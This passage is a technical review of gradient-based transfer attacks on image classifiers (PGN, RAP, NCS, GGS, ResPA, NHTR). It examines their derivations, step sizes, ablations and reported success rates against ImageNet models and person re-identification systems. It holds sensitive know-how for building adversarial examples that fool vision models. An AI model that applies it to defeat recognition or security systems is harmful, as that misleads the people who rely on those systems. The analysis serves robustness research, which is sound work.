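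The averaged penalty still detects narrow peaks, even though the gradients on opposite sides of the top cancel and average to zero. PGN penalises each neighbour's gradient norm separately, and norms can't cancel because they are never negative.

**The neighbours' loss replaces the image's own loss.** The ideal objective uses the loss at the adversarial example and needs the neighbours only for the penalty, whereas PGN uses the neighbours for both. Ge and colleagues justify this by assuming that $\zeta$ is small, so that raising the loss at a neighbour is equivalent to raising it at the image. However, they set $\zeta = 3\epsilon$, which is 48 on the 0 to 255 scale. The noise is then about 1.7 times as long as the largest allowed perturbation, and the loss can change a great deal over that distance.

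This substitution brings neighbourhood averaging into the attack. If $\lambda$ is zero, the ideal objective reduces to the surrogate's ordinary loss, but PGN's objective reduces to the smoothed loss that vr-IGSM maximises. PGN could therefore transfer well even if the penalty had no effect.

The two-peak example shows the effect of each change, again with $\zeta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.2$:

| Quantity the attacker maximises | At the top of the narrow peak | At the top of the broad peak |
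|---|---|---|
| Loss | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Loss minus the penalty at the same point | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Average loss over neighbours | 9.33 | 9.97 |
| Average loss minus average penalty (PGN) | 5.33 | 9.93 |
| Loss minus the largest penalty nearby (ideal) | 4.00 | 9.92 |

Averaging the loss alone makes the attacker choose the broad peak, by a margin of 0.64. Adding the penalty widens the margin to 4.6, close to the ideal objective's 5.92.

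The other simplifications probably matter less. The comparison with double backpropagation showed that the finite difference keeps most of the benefit of the exact penalty. Momentum mixes in gradients from images at earlier steps, so the attack doesn't exactly follow the objective at the current image, but by the tenth step the running sum includes gradients from 200 neighbours instead of 20.

### The length of the downhill step

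PGN's derivation normalises the downhill step by the gradient's Euclidean length, but its printed algorithm uses the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Both then multiply the result by $\alpha = 1.6/255$, or about 0.0063 with pixel values between 0 and 1. The README of the official repository, *PGN* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023), doesn't specify which version the script uses.

In the derivation's version, the step has a Euclidean length of 0.0063 and changes an average pixel by about 0.00001 on the 0 to 1 scale. In the printed version, the changes to all pixels add up to 0.0063, so an average pixel changes by only about 0.00000002 on the same scale. This is less than the gap between adjacent single-precision numbers above one half, so many pixels would not change. The two gradients would then be almost identical, and the penalty would practically vanish.

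The published results suggest that the code doesn't follow the printed version. When Ge and colleagues reduced the step $\alpha$ from 0.0063 to 0.00001, the success rate on Inception-v4 fell by about six percentage points. If the penalty had already vanished at 0.0063, reducing the step should have made almost no difference.

These results can't show whether the step is as short as the derivation implies. If the code divided by the mean absolute value instead of the sum, for example, the average pixel would move by 1.6, as much as in a full step of the attack. The second gradient would then come from a clearly different image, and the difference between the two gradients would be a poor estimate of the local curvature. The attack might still work well, but the derivation would no longer explain its success.

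### Results on undefended convolutional networks

Ge and colleagues tested PGN on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They used four undefended convolutional networks, each in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other three. Their strongest baseline was RAP, or reverse adversarial perturbation, an earlier attack that also looks for flat regions. The table gives success rates from Inception-v3 and the mean over all 12 pairs:

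| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Mean of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.0 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 61.4 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 74.8 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| EMI-FGSM | 80.7 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| RAP | 84.5 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 79.7 |
| PGN | 90.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 86.6 |

PGN beats RAP by about seven points on average and leads on every pair. Ge and colleagues ran each attack ten times, and PGN's standard deviation on these pairs was always below one point, so random sampling doesn't explain the lead. PGN also fooled each surrogate at least 99.6% of the time.

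PGN's lead over EMI-FGSM shrinks when the attacker has several surrogates. With adversarial examples made jointly on the three Inception-family networks, PGN fooled ResNet-101 94.2% of the time and ResNet-152 94.6%. EMI-FGSM reached 92.3% and 93.0% with roughly a quarter of the gradient evaluations. Combining several gradients per step still helped considerably, since MI-FGSM, which uses one, reached only 66.8% and 68.4%.

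PGN also outperformed RAP and MI-FGSM on the small images of CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its mean success rate over eight other networks was 79.1%, compared with 72.2% for RAP and 47.1% for MI-FGSM. With ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 88.9%, 83.4% and 68.6%.

Combining PGN with input transformations had mixed effects. With examples crafted on Inception-v3, PGN alone had an average success rate of 87.1% against the three undefended targets. Adding random resizing and padding (DIM) raised this to 90.9%, and mixing in other images (Admix) raised it to 90.3%. Blurring the gradient (TIM) lowered it to 82.2%.

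### Choosing δ, ζ and N

The coefficient $\delta$ divides the weight between the gradient at each neighbour and the gradient at the point downhill from it. PGN is plain neighbourhood averaging with momentum at $\delta = 0$ and uses only the downhill gradients at $\delta = 1$. With $\zeta$ fixed at $3\epsilon$, Ge and colleagues found that attack success rose with $\delta$ up to a peak at 0.5, where the two gradients count equally.

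PGN's success against undefended models peaked at a radius of $3\epsilon$. Its success against adversarially trained models was still rising there, but beyond $4.5\epsilon$ success fell on all targets. A radius of $3\epsilon$ is twice the $1.5\epsilon$ that Wang and He chose for VMI-FGSM and close to the $3.5\epsilon$ that Zhu and colleagues chose for GRA. Zhu and colleagues credited GRA's weighting by gradient similarity with making such a wide neighbourhood usable. PGN works at almost the same radius without that weighting, which makes their explanation less convincing.

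Success was lowest with a single neighbour, rose quickly as the number of neighbours increased to about 12, and improved only slightly after that. Because each neighbour requires two gradients, using 12 instead of 20 would cut the attack from 400 gradient evaluations to 240, apparently with little loss of transferability.

Niu and colleagues criticise this kind of sampling, arguing that averages over independent random neighbours are unstable and can point away from the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the attack transfers better but is weaker. Additional neighbours help only slightly, which suggests that instability is not a serious problem for PGN at $N = 20$, at least with momentum. PGN's near-perfect success on the surrogate is weaker evidence against the criticism, because an image can fool the surrogate without having a high loss.

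### How much the penalty and the averaging each contribute

Two further experiments by Ge and colleagues make it possible to estimate the two effects separately. In one, they left out the random neighbours and applied the two-gradient penalty at the current image in MI-FGSM. In the other, they kept the 20 neighbours but shortened the downhill step to 0.00001. This nearly removes the penalty, so the result is close to plain averaging. All the figures are for examples made on Inception-v3:

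| Version | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (MI-FGSM) | 50.8 | 46.3 |
| Penalty without neighbours | 56.4 | 53.3 |
| Neighbours with almost no penalty | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| Both (PGN) | 91.6 | 90.6 |

The penalty adds about six points on average, whether or not the attack samples neighbours. Averaging over neighbours adds almost 37 points, about six sevenths of PGN's improvement over MI-FGSM on these targets.

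The black-box averages show the same imbalance. Across six targets, three of them adversarially trained, adding the penalty without neighbourhood averaging raised MI-FGSM's average from 33.9% to 37.7%, while the full attack averaged 72.8%.

A short step makes the two gradients at each neighbour nearly identical, but PGN still averages over 20 neighbours. When the two gradients coincide, it becomes vr-IGSM with momentum, uniform noise and a wide radius. Ge and colleagues say instead that PGN degrades to MI-FGSM, but this is inconsistent with their own figures, in which the short-step version fools Inception-v4 85.3% of the time and MI-FGSM only about 51%.

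The estimate is imperfect because the short-step version does not remove the penalty completely, as $\delta = 0$ would. But lengthening the step from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changed success on these two targets by only about a point in either direction, so whatever penalty remained probably had little effect.

The rows also come from separate experiments, and the results for ResNet-101 don't match between them. Full PGN fools it 81.2% of the time in the main comparison but 89.1% in the step-length experiment. Plain I-FGSM fools it 26.7% of the time in one experiment and 38.1% in another. Ge and colleagues may have used different versions of ResNet-101. For the two targets in the table, PGN's scores in the main comparison and the step-length experiment differ by only about a point.

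The penalty's contribution is smaller but consistent. Ge and colleagues added it, without extra sampling, to six existing attacks. On the three undefended targets, the average gain ranged from 3.5 points for EMI-FGSM to 7.3 for RAP. In PGN, more neighbours would probably have helped less than the penalty does, because success had almost levelled off by $N = 20$. The second gradient therefore seems better used for the penalty than for another neighbour.

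But the penalty doesn't make up for less effective averaging. Adding it to VMI-FGSM raised the mean on those three targets from 70.5% to 75.2%, still 12 points below PGN. It is less clear why VMI-FGSM's averaging is less effective, since both methods use 20 neighbours. Its radius is half as large as PGN's, but Wang and He found that a wider radius didn't help VMI-FGSM against undefended models. The remaining difference is that VMI-FGSM combines a raw gradient at the current image with a correction from the previous step, whereas PGN uses only the current neighbours.

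The short-step result also helps to explain GRA. Zhu and colleagues never compared their similarity weighting with a plain average at a similar radius, but comparing GRA with the short-step version of PGN comes close to that test. Short-step PGN scores about 85% on the two targets above, while GRA averages about 84% on undefended models with Inception-v3 as the source. The figures come from different papers and slightly different sets of targets, but they do not suggest that the weighting improves on a plain average over a wide neighbourhood.

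The comparison between the exact penalty and the finite difference may be less informative about the penalty than it first appeared. In that experiment, the finite-difference penalty raised I-FGSM's success on Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101 by about nine points. When Ge and colleagues explicitly left out random sampling, the same penalty raised I-FGSM's success on those targets by only 4.5 points. They describe the earlier experiment as optimising the objective at a random neighbour. If they did sample a neighbour at each step, some of the nine-point gain came from sampling rather than the penalty.

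### The larger gain reported for GNP

Wu and colleagues, who developed GNP, found a much larger benefit from the penalty without any neighbourhood sampling. The table compares their result with two others, all for MI-FGSM at a budget of 16/255 and all averaged over undefended convolutional networks:

| Study | Surrogate | Steps | MI-FGSM | With penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 10 | 48.7 | 54.9 | 6 |
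| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10 | 49.6 | 59.5 | 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100 | 62.7 | 79.0 | 16 |

The budget can't explain the difference, since it is the same in all three rows. The surrogate may explain some of it, and so may the penalty strength. GNP's usual settings give $\lambda = 0.008$, while PGN's give about 0.003 if the code follows the derivation. GNP also computes its second gradient at a point uphill, while PGN computes it at a point downhill.

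The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the closest available check on the results of Wu and colleagues because it uses the same surrogate and budget, and two target architectures appear in both studies. On Inception-v3, GNP leads MI-FGSM by 18 points in the original paper but by 8 in the benchmark. On MobileNet-v2, it leads by 18 points in the original paper and 10 in the benchmark. The lead in the benchmark is therefore about half as large.

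The most obvious remaining difference is the number of steps. Each step changes a pixel by only 0.16 in a 100-step attack, compared with 1.6 in a ten-step attack. Shorter steps may let an unpenalised attack settle into narrow peaks that longer steps jump over, which would give the penalty more to correct. This is plausible but untested, since none of the three studies ran the penalty with both 10 and 100 steps. The images also differ, because Wu and colleagues kept only those that all their models classified correctly.

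If the benchmark's version of GNP doesn't use momentum, the gain would also be 30 points instead of 10, so we can't tell from the benchmark how large the penalty's effect is. Measuring it would require running both versions of the penalty from the same surrogate, at equal strength and with both 10 and 100 steps.

The benchmark supports the finding that averaging matters more than the penalty in PGN. On its three undefended convolutional targets, PGN averages 86.8%. GRA, which samples neighbours without a gradient-norm penalty, averages 83.3%, and GNP, which has only the penalty, averages 59.5%. GRA also shrinks the steps of fluctuating pixels, but that probably adds five points at most.

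The benchmark is not a fully independent test of PGN, because Zhijin Ge and Xiaosen Wang worked on both. According to PGN's official repository, its code is also part of TransferAttack, the framework behind the benchmark.

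## Later variants: chosen neighbours and curvature penalties

PGN samples its neighbours at random and takes one short step downhill from each. Related attacks change one or both of these choices. Some pick neighbours likely to have unusually low or high loss, and others replace the gradient-norm penalty with a different measure of flatness. Their derivations look different, but in practice most follow a weighted average of gradients at points near the image and differ mainly in where those points lie.

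### The lowest loss in the neighbourhood

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Zeyu Qin and colleagues published in 2022, came before PGN. It maximises the lowest loss anywhere near the adversarial example:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \xi} J(x' + n, y) ,$$

within the usual perturbation budget. Here $n$ is a second perturbation that works against the attacker, and $\xi$ limits its size. An example does well only if its loss stays high under the worst possible $n$. With $\xi = 0.4$, the attacker in the two-peak example therefore chooses the broad peak.

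RAP approximates the inner minimum with a loop. At each step of the attack, it starts from the current image and takes about ten sign-gradient steps downhill, without changing any pixel by more than 16. It then computes the gradient at the low point it reaches and uses that gradient to update the current image. Like the noisy copies in vr-IGSM, the low point is used only to measure the gradient.

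RAP also starts its inner loop late, after 100 of its 400 steps have run as ordinary attack steps. This is sensible because there is no high loss to protect at the beginning, and it saves computation. Even so, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) count 3,100 gradient evaluations per image for RAP, 100 for the ordinary steps and ten for each of the other 300.

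Shortening the inner loop to one step shows how RAP is related to PGN. Suppose that step has Euclidean length $s$ and goes straight downhill, along $-u$. The attack then follows

$$\nabla J(x' - su, y) ,$$

which is PGN's second gradient, computed at the image itself instead of at a random neighbour. It corresponds to $\delta = 1$ in PGN's formula, so this version of RAP is a gradient-norm penalty with $\lambda = s$.

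The full version of RAP searches much further away than PGN. It can change every pixel by 16 in its downhill search, whereas PGN's downhill step changes an average pixel by about 0.003 if its code follows the derivation. RAP can therefore detect steep regions that a penalty measured at one point would miss.

RAP nevertheless transfers less well than PGN. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, its average success rate on six undefended convolutional networks was 77.5% from Inception-v3 and 78.3% from ResNet-50. PGN reached 86.7% and 90.3% with about an eighth of the gradient evaluations. This is most likely because RAP follows the gradient at a single point, so it lacks the neighbourhood averaging that accounts for most of PGN's success. The worst possible shift may also poorly represent how a particular target differs from the surrogate.

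### Neighbours with a low loss

Qiu and colleagues combine random neighbours with a search for a low loss around each one. They call the attack neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), and later versions of the work use the name Maximin Expected Flatness. The attacker draws $N$ random neighbours $x_i$ within a radius of $2\epsilon$ and solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \gamma} \left[\, \operatorname{mean}_i J(x_i', y) - \lambda\, \operatorname{sd}_i J(x_i', y) \,\right] .$$

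The inner minimisation moves each neighbour a short distance $\gamma$ to where the objective is lower. The outer maximisation then searches for an image whose shifted neighbours have losses that are high on average and close to one another.

Penalising the standard deviation is much like penalising the gradient norm. When the neighbourhood radius $\zeta$ is small, the loss at a random neighbour $x' + r$ differs from the loss at $x'$ by about $\nabla J \cdot r$. For uniform noise, the standard deviation of this difference is $\zeta\|\nabla J\|_2/\sqrt{3}$. Qiu and colleagues use the same connection to argue that PGN is a special case of NCS. Their constant is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, about 518 for these images, because they derive it as if every neighbour lay along the gradient.

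The standard deviation term in the NCS objective has almost no influence at the chosen settings if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Differentiating the objective shows that a neighbour whose loss is $k$ standard deviations above the mean gets a relative weight of $1 - \lambda k$. Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006 on this scale. A neighbour two standard deviations above the mean would then lose only about 0.1% of its weight, and NCS would in effect be a plain average over shifted neighbours. If the code instead uses pixel values from 0 to 255, $\lambda$ is 0.16 and the term does matter.

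The argument for shifting the neighbours is that the losses of random ones become too similar as the attack reaches flatter regions of the loss surface, so their standard deviation no longer helps choose the next step. Qiu and colleagues tracked the spread of losses during attacks on Inception-v3 and found that it stayed low for random neighbours and was clearly higher for shifted ones.

Searching properly around 20 neighbours would take at least 20 extra gradient evaluations per step. NCS avoids these by reusing gradients from earlier steps. The simple version moves each neighbour against the gradient $g_{t-1,i}$ that the attack computed at the neighbour with the same number one step earlier:

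$$x_i' = x_i - \gamma\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t-1,i}) .$$

Qiu and colleagues prefer a version that replaces $g_{t-1,i}$ with the difference $g_{t-2,i} - g_{t-1,i}$. In both versions, the attack then computes one gradient at each shifted neighbour, averages the gradients and updates the image as in MI-FGSM. This takes 200 gradient evaluations over ten steps, half as many as PGN.

The shift $\gamma$ is only $0.15\epsilon$, or 2.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with a sampling radius of 32. It can still matter because it moves every pixel in a chosen direction, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. For a linear loss with normally distributed derivatives, a shift of 2.4 along the exact gradient signs changes the loss about 50 times as much as typical noise within ±32.

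It is less clear that the reused gradients lead towards a lower loss. The attack draws new random neighbours at each step, so neighbours with the same number at successive steps are unrelated. In the preferred version, the direction also depends on how the gradient is changing. If a pixel's derivative has fallen from 5 to 3, the difference is +2 and the pixel moves down, towards a lower loss, but if it has risen from 3 to 5, the difference is −2 and the pixel moves up, towards a higher loss. At the second step, only one earlier gradient exists and the printed algorithm sets the other to zero, so it shifts every neighbour towards a higher loss.

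Qiu and colleagues report that the reused directions have a high cosine similarity to the true gradients, especially in the preferred version. This would make sense if derivatives usually shrink as the attack raises the loss. A more direct test would check whether the shifted neighbours have a lower loss than the random ones, since a wider spread of losses doesn't prove that they do.

The experiment on $\gamma$ isolates the effect of shifting, because $\gamma = 0$ gives plain random sampling. With examples made on Inception-v3, attack success rose until $\gamma$ reached $0.15\epsilon$ and fell sharply from $0.2\epsilon$ onward. The chosen value is therefore close to a steep drop and may not work as well with other surrogates.

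### Neighbours uphill

The Gradient-Guided Sampling attack (GGS), which Niu and colleagues published in November 2025, places its neighbours on the uphill side of the image. For each pixel of the $i$-th neighbour, it draws a random distance $|p|$ between 0 and $2\epsilon$ and takes the direction from the gradient at the neighbour before:

$$\hat x_i = x_t + |p| \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}), \qquad g_i = \nabla J(\hat x_i, y) .$$

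The first direction comes from a random image. The attack averages the gradients at 20 neighbours and updates the image as in MI-FGSM, for a total of 200 gradient evaluations. The neighbours' average distance from the current image is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is also the most the perturbation budget allows between the finished example and the original.

Each neighbour starts from the current image, not from the previous neighbour, so successive points don't drift away from it. If a pixel's derivative has the same sign everywhere nearby, all its samples after the first lie uphill, and the attack measures whether the loss keeps rising there. If the loss peaks nearby, the samples fall on both sides of the peak.

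Suppose one pixel contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}(v-5)^2$ to the loss, where $v$ is the change from its current value. A sample at $v = 20$ is past the peak and has a derivative of −15, so the next sample lies on the other side. At $v = -20$ the derivative is 25, so $v$ increases again for the following sample. The average of −15 and 25 is 5, which points towards the peak.

Niu and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploitation (a high loss) and exploration (a flat region). The gradient's direction is meant to raise the loss, and the random distances keep the samples spread out. They say that PGN finds flat regions but reaches a lower peak loss, and that their plots of average loss around 32 adversarial examples show GGS finding regions that are both flat and high in loss.

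The ablation compares three ways of choosing neighbours, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Momentum-guided sampling takes each direction from the sum of all the gradients so far within the step, instead of from the latest one. The averages cover eight other models, three of them adversarially trained:

| Sampling direction | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3 | 63.7 |
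| Sum of earlier gradients in the step | 97.5 | 58.8 |
| Previous gradient only | 99.3 | 79.9 |

Sampling along the previous gradient improves transfer by 16 points over random sampling without using more neighbours, but sampling along the sum of gradients makes transfer worse. Niu and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety, because a few early gradients fix the sum's direction and later samples all lie on the same side. They found that the later gradients in momentum-guided sampling were very similar to the step's final average, while those in GGS were not. Similarly, in EMI-FGSM, sampling along the latest gradient worked better than sampling along a longer history.

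GGS can also choose the neighbours for other attacks. On five undefended targets, PGN averages 74.5% with random neighbours and 82.2% with neighbours chosen by GGS. GGS alone averages 82.6%, using half as many gradient evaluations as the combination. The gradient-norm penalty therefore no longer seems to improve transfer to undefended models once GGS chooses the neighbours.

Combining GGS with PGN could still help at a different sampling radius. GGS works best on undefended models at $2\epsilon$, but the combination may have kept PGN's usual $3\epsilon$. Adding guided neighbours to GRA, whose usual radius is $3.5\epsilon$, raised GRA's average from 70.8% to 76.8%, which is still below GGS alone.

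RAP searches for points with a lower loss, while GGS searches for points with a higher one. GGS works better, so an attack can transfer well without seeking the worst neighbour. Its success resembles the gains from looking ahead in NI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, combined with averaging over a wide area.

### A residual direction for the second gradient

The Residual Perturbation Attack (ResPA), introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025), keeps random neighbours but changes the direction of the step to the point where the second gradient is computed. PGN takes this step straight downhill. Peng and colleagues argue that when the neighbourhood contains a very steep area, the downhill direction is more likely to lead there, and that improving the loss at the steepest point may do little for the surface as a whole.

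ResPA therefore keeps a running average $e_t$ of the gradients it followed at earlier steps. It mixes this average with the current gradient $G$ to form a reference gradient, and subtracts the reference from $G$:

$$M = \theta\, e_t + (1-\theta)\, G, \qquad g^{\mathrm{res}} = G - M = \theta\,(G - e_t) .$$

The residual $g^{\mathrm{res}}$ is the part of the current gradient that differs from the past ones. The attack moves each neighbour $x_i$ a distance $\rho$ against this residual and combines the two gradients much as PGN does:

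$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla J(x_i, y) + \gamma\,\nabla J\!\left(x_i - \rho\,\frac{g^{\mathrm{res}}}{\|g^{\mathrm{res}}\|},\, y\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.6 .$$

Here $\gamma$ is a weight, the counterpart of $\delta$ in PGN, rather than a distance as in NCS. After averaging over the neighbours, the attack updates its momentum and its running average.

The attack divides the residual by its length, which cancels the factor $\theta$ in $\theta(G - e_t)$, so $\theta$ affects the direction only through how quickly the running average discounts old gradients. This fits the finding that success on ResNet-50's targets hardly changed once $\theta$ was above 0.2. At the first step the running average is zero, so the residual points the same way as the ordinary gradient.

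Peng and colleagues say that subtracting the reference suppresses the current gradient in sharp areas. This suppression can't work by shortening the step, because the residual is divided by its length. Subtracting the average also removes the steady part of the gradient and leaves the fluctuations, so the step may still lead to a steep area.

When fluctuations dominate the gradient, the residual points in nearly the same direction as the ordinary gradient. Suppose again that the current gradient has a shared part of length 1 and perpendicular noise of length 3, and that the running average contains nine tenths of the shared part and no noise. The residual then has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the ordinary gradient, so ResPA and PGN should perform similarly under these conditions.

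ResPA and PGN perform similarly on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues tested three surrogates, and ResPA's average success rate on five undefended targets was higher than PGN's by 1.5 points from Inception-v3, 0.6 from ResNet-50 and 0.5 from DenseNet-121. Half a point on 1,000 images is five images per target. Peng and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, but in the repeated runs by Qiu and colleagues, PGN's success rate on a single target had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the two smaller margins could easily be due to chance.

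The comparison also put PGN at a disadvantage. To treat the sampling attacks alike, Peng and colleagues gave each of them five neighbours within $1.5\epsilon$, whereas PGN normally uses 20 within $3\epsilon$. Their other experiments vary the radius, the number of neighbours, $\theta$ and $\gamma$, but none replaces the residual with the ordinary gradient while keeping everything else fixed. PGN comes close to that test, and its slightly weaker results suggest that the residual adds little.

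ResPA had a clearer advantage on person re-identification, the task of matching photographs of the same person from different cameras. On one public dataset, four models' first matches were correct 90.8% of the time on average before any attack. Attacks generated on ResNet-50 cut that rate to 26.5% with ResPA and 30.2% with PGN. The residual may help more on this task, although TPA, an earlier flatness-based attack, came close at 27.0%.

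### Two orders of flatness

Zhang and colleagues combine two definitions of flatness to deal with what they call deceptive flatness, a small flat area surrounded by steep ground. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in loss within a radius $\xi$ of the adversarial example, which is the kind of flatness RAP seeks. First-order flatness is $\xi$ times the largest gradient norm in the same neighbourhood, which PGN tries to keep small. In symbols,

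$$\Psi_0 = \max_{\|z - x'\| \le \xi} \left[J(x') - J(z)\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \max_{\|z - x'\| \le \xi} \|\nabla J(z)\|_2 .$$

Smaller values mean flatter ground. The dual-order attack subtracts a multiple of the average of $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$ from the loss.

If $\xi$ is a Euclidean radius, $\Psi_0$ can never exceed $\Psi_1$, because the loss can't fall by more than the distance times the steepest slope. If the true value of $\Psi_1$ is small, there are therefore no large gradients anywhere in the neighbourhood. An attack that relies on $\Psi_1$ can fail only because it measures the gradient at a few points instead of finding the maximum, or because the large gradients lie beyond the radius. Better sampling might fix the problem just as effectively as a second definition.

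In practice, the attack computes four gradients around each of 20 neighbours:

1. Compute $g_0$ at the neighbour.
2. Step downhill and compute $g_1$. The difference $g_1 - g_0$ stands in for the zeroth-order term.
3. Return to the neighbour, step against $g_1 - g_0$ and compute $g_2$.
4. Step downhill from there and compute $g_3$. The difference $g_3 - g_2$ stands in for the first-order term.

For a short downhill step, $g_1 - g_0$ is proportional to $-Hu$, and $Hu$ is the direction in which the gradient norm grows fastest. The third step moves against this difference, so it leads to a steeper point, where the last two gradients measure the change in slope.

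The attack combines the four gradients as

$$g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + \lambda_f\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 - g_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_3 - g_2)\right] .$$

Zhang and colleagues added $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ to keep the combined gradient pointing uphill, but with their settings these additions far outweigh the penalty. They set $\lambda_f$ to half the step size, about 0.003 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This gives $g_0$ and $g_2$ weights of about 0.998 and $g_1$ and $g_3$ weights of about 1.002, so the result is almost exactly a plain sum of the four gradients. On a 0 to 255 scale, the weights would be 0.6 and 1.4, and the penalty would have a noticeable effect.

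The length of the steps is uncertain for the same reason as in PGN. Taken literally, the printed algorithm would make the whole attack nearly the same as plain averaging over 20 neighbours. The ablation suggests that the code takes longer steps, because the four gradients do much better than one. These are averages over two convolutional networks and two vision transformers:

| Version | From Inception-v3 | From Inception-ResNet-v2 | Gradient evaluations |
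|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours, one gradient each | 61.4 | 64.1 | 200 |
| Random neighbours, four gradients each | 71.5 | 76.5 | 800 |
| Chosen neighbours, four gradients each | 73.2 | 77.8 | 800 |

The extra gradients add 10 to 12 points but quadruple the computation. A comparison with plain averaging over 80 neighbours, which takes the same computation, would show how much of the gain comes from where the extra gradients are taken. Adding random neighbours beyond about 20 usually helps little, so computation alone probably doesn't explain a gain this large. But the ablation gives no evidence that the penalty helped, and the penalty may have had almost no weight.

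The last row adds a sampling rule that Zhang and colleagues call MonteCarlo Adversarial Sampling. It shifts each random neighbour by up to 2.4 per pixel, using a decaying sum of the gradients at earlier neighbours in the same step. They present this as a way to move away from places the attack has already sampled. But two minus signs in the printed formula cancel, so the shift is in the direction of that sum.

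This makes the rule a gentler form of the momentum-guided sampling that reduced transfer in Niu and colleagues' tests. It may be harmless here because the neighbours also have random noise of up to 48 per pixel, which keeps them spread out. The rule adds only one to two points.

### Penalising curvature

Curvature differs between a narrow peak and a broad one even at the exact top, where the gradient norm is zero for both. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (Long, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value.

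They began by subtracting a multiple of the trace, as one would when training a network to reach a flat minimum. This has the wrong effect at a maximum, where the surface curves downwards and the trace is negative. The second derivative is −100 for the narrow peak $12 - 50d^2$ and −1 for the broad peak $10 - 0.5d^2$. Subtracting 0.05 times these values from the peak heights gives 17 and 10.05, so the attacker would favour the narrow peak even more strongly.

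Long and colleagues therefore reversed the sign. Their attack, negative Hessian trace regularisation (NHTR), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\, J(x', y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}\,H(x') \,\right] ,$$

where $x'$ is now a random neighbour of the adversarial example. At the tops of the two peaks, the quantity in brackets is now 7 for the narrow peak and 9.95 for the broad one.

Plain neighbourhood averaging already includes a Hessian-trace penalty, with weight $\lambda = \zeta^2/6$ for uniform noise within a small radius $\zeta$, so NHTR strengthens an existing effect. The trace is an imperfect measure of flatness, because strong upward curvature in one direction can cancel strong downward curvature in another.

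**Estimating the trace.** Adding up 268,203 second derivatives one by one would be far too slow. Hutchinson's estimator avoids this by using random directions: if the entries of $v$ are independent standard normal values, the average of $v^\top H v$ equals the trace. For the two-pixel Hessian $\mathrm{diag}(50, 0)$, $v^\top H v$ is $50v_1^2$, which averages 50. A finite difference then replaces the Hessian with three values of the loss:

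$$v^\top H v \approx \frac{J(x + hv) + J(x - hv) - 2J(x)}{h^2} .$$

Long and colleagues also replace the random directions with a single one, the direction of the gradient, because earlier work suggests that curvature is high there. This saves computation, but the result no longer estimates the trace. In the two-pixel example with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the curvature along $u$ is 18, while the trace is 50. The attack therefore penalises curvature in only one direction, although the method's name and stated aim refer to all directions.

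**The update.** At each random neighbour, the attack computes the gradient $g'$, then two more gradients a short distance uphill and downhill, $g_+$ and $g_-$. It combines them as

$$\delta\, g' + \frac{1-\delta}{2}\,(g_+ + g_-), \qquad \delta = 1 - 2\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ has absorbed the factor $1/h^2$. With 20 neighbours and ten steps, this takes 600 gradient evaluations. For $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the update is a weighted average of gradients at three points on a line, much like a short version of EMI-FGSM's line placed at each neighbour.

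NHTR and PGN behave differently on a quadratic loss. The gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so $g_+$ and $g_-$ average exactly to $g'$, and NHTR reduces to plain neighbourhood averaging. PGN still lowers the gradient norm because it uses only the downhill point, whereas the uphill point in NHTR cancels that effect. NHTR is therefore not a stronger version of PGN's penalty, and its results are evidence that an attack can transfer well without penalising the gradient norm.

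Setting $\delta = 1$ removes the curvature term and leaves an average over the same random neighbours, so comparing results at $\delta = 1$ and at the chosen $\delta$ would isolate the term's effect. Comparison with PGN is less direct because PGN both lacks the curvature term and adds a gradient-norm penalty.

### How much the variants gain over PGN

The table gives average success rates on undefended targets, with PGN first and the newer attack second. All the tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The targets differ between rows, so the gain over PGN is more informative than the success rates themselves.

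| Attack | From Inception-v3 | From a ResNet | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCS | 86.7 → 89.3 | 90.3 → 93.6 | 400 → 200 |
| GGS | 56.0 → 63.9 | 74.5 → 82.6 | 400 → 200 |
| ResPA | 64.4 → 66.0 | 85.3 → 85.8 | 100 → about 100 |
| Dual-order attack | 87.0 → 91.9 | 88.9 → 92.2 | 400 → 800 |
| NHTR | 64.1 → 69.7 | 69.3 → 78.8 | 400 → 600 |

The ResNet surrogate was ResNet-101 for NHTR and ResNet-50 for the others. Each row comes from the team that designed the newer attack, and that team had more reason to tune its own method than to tune PGN.

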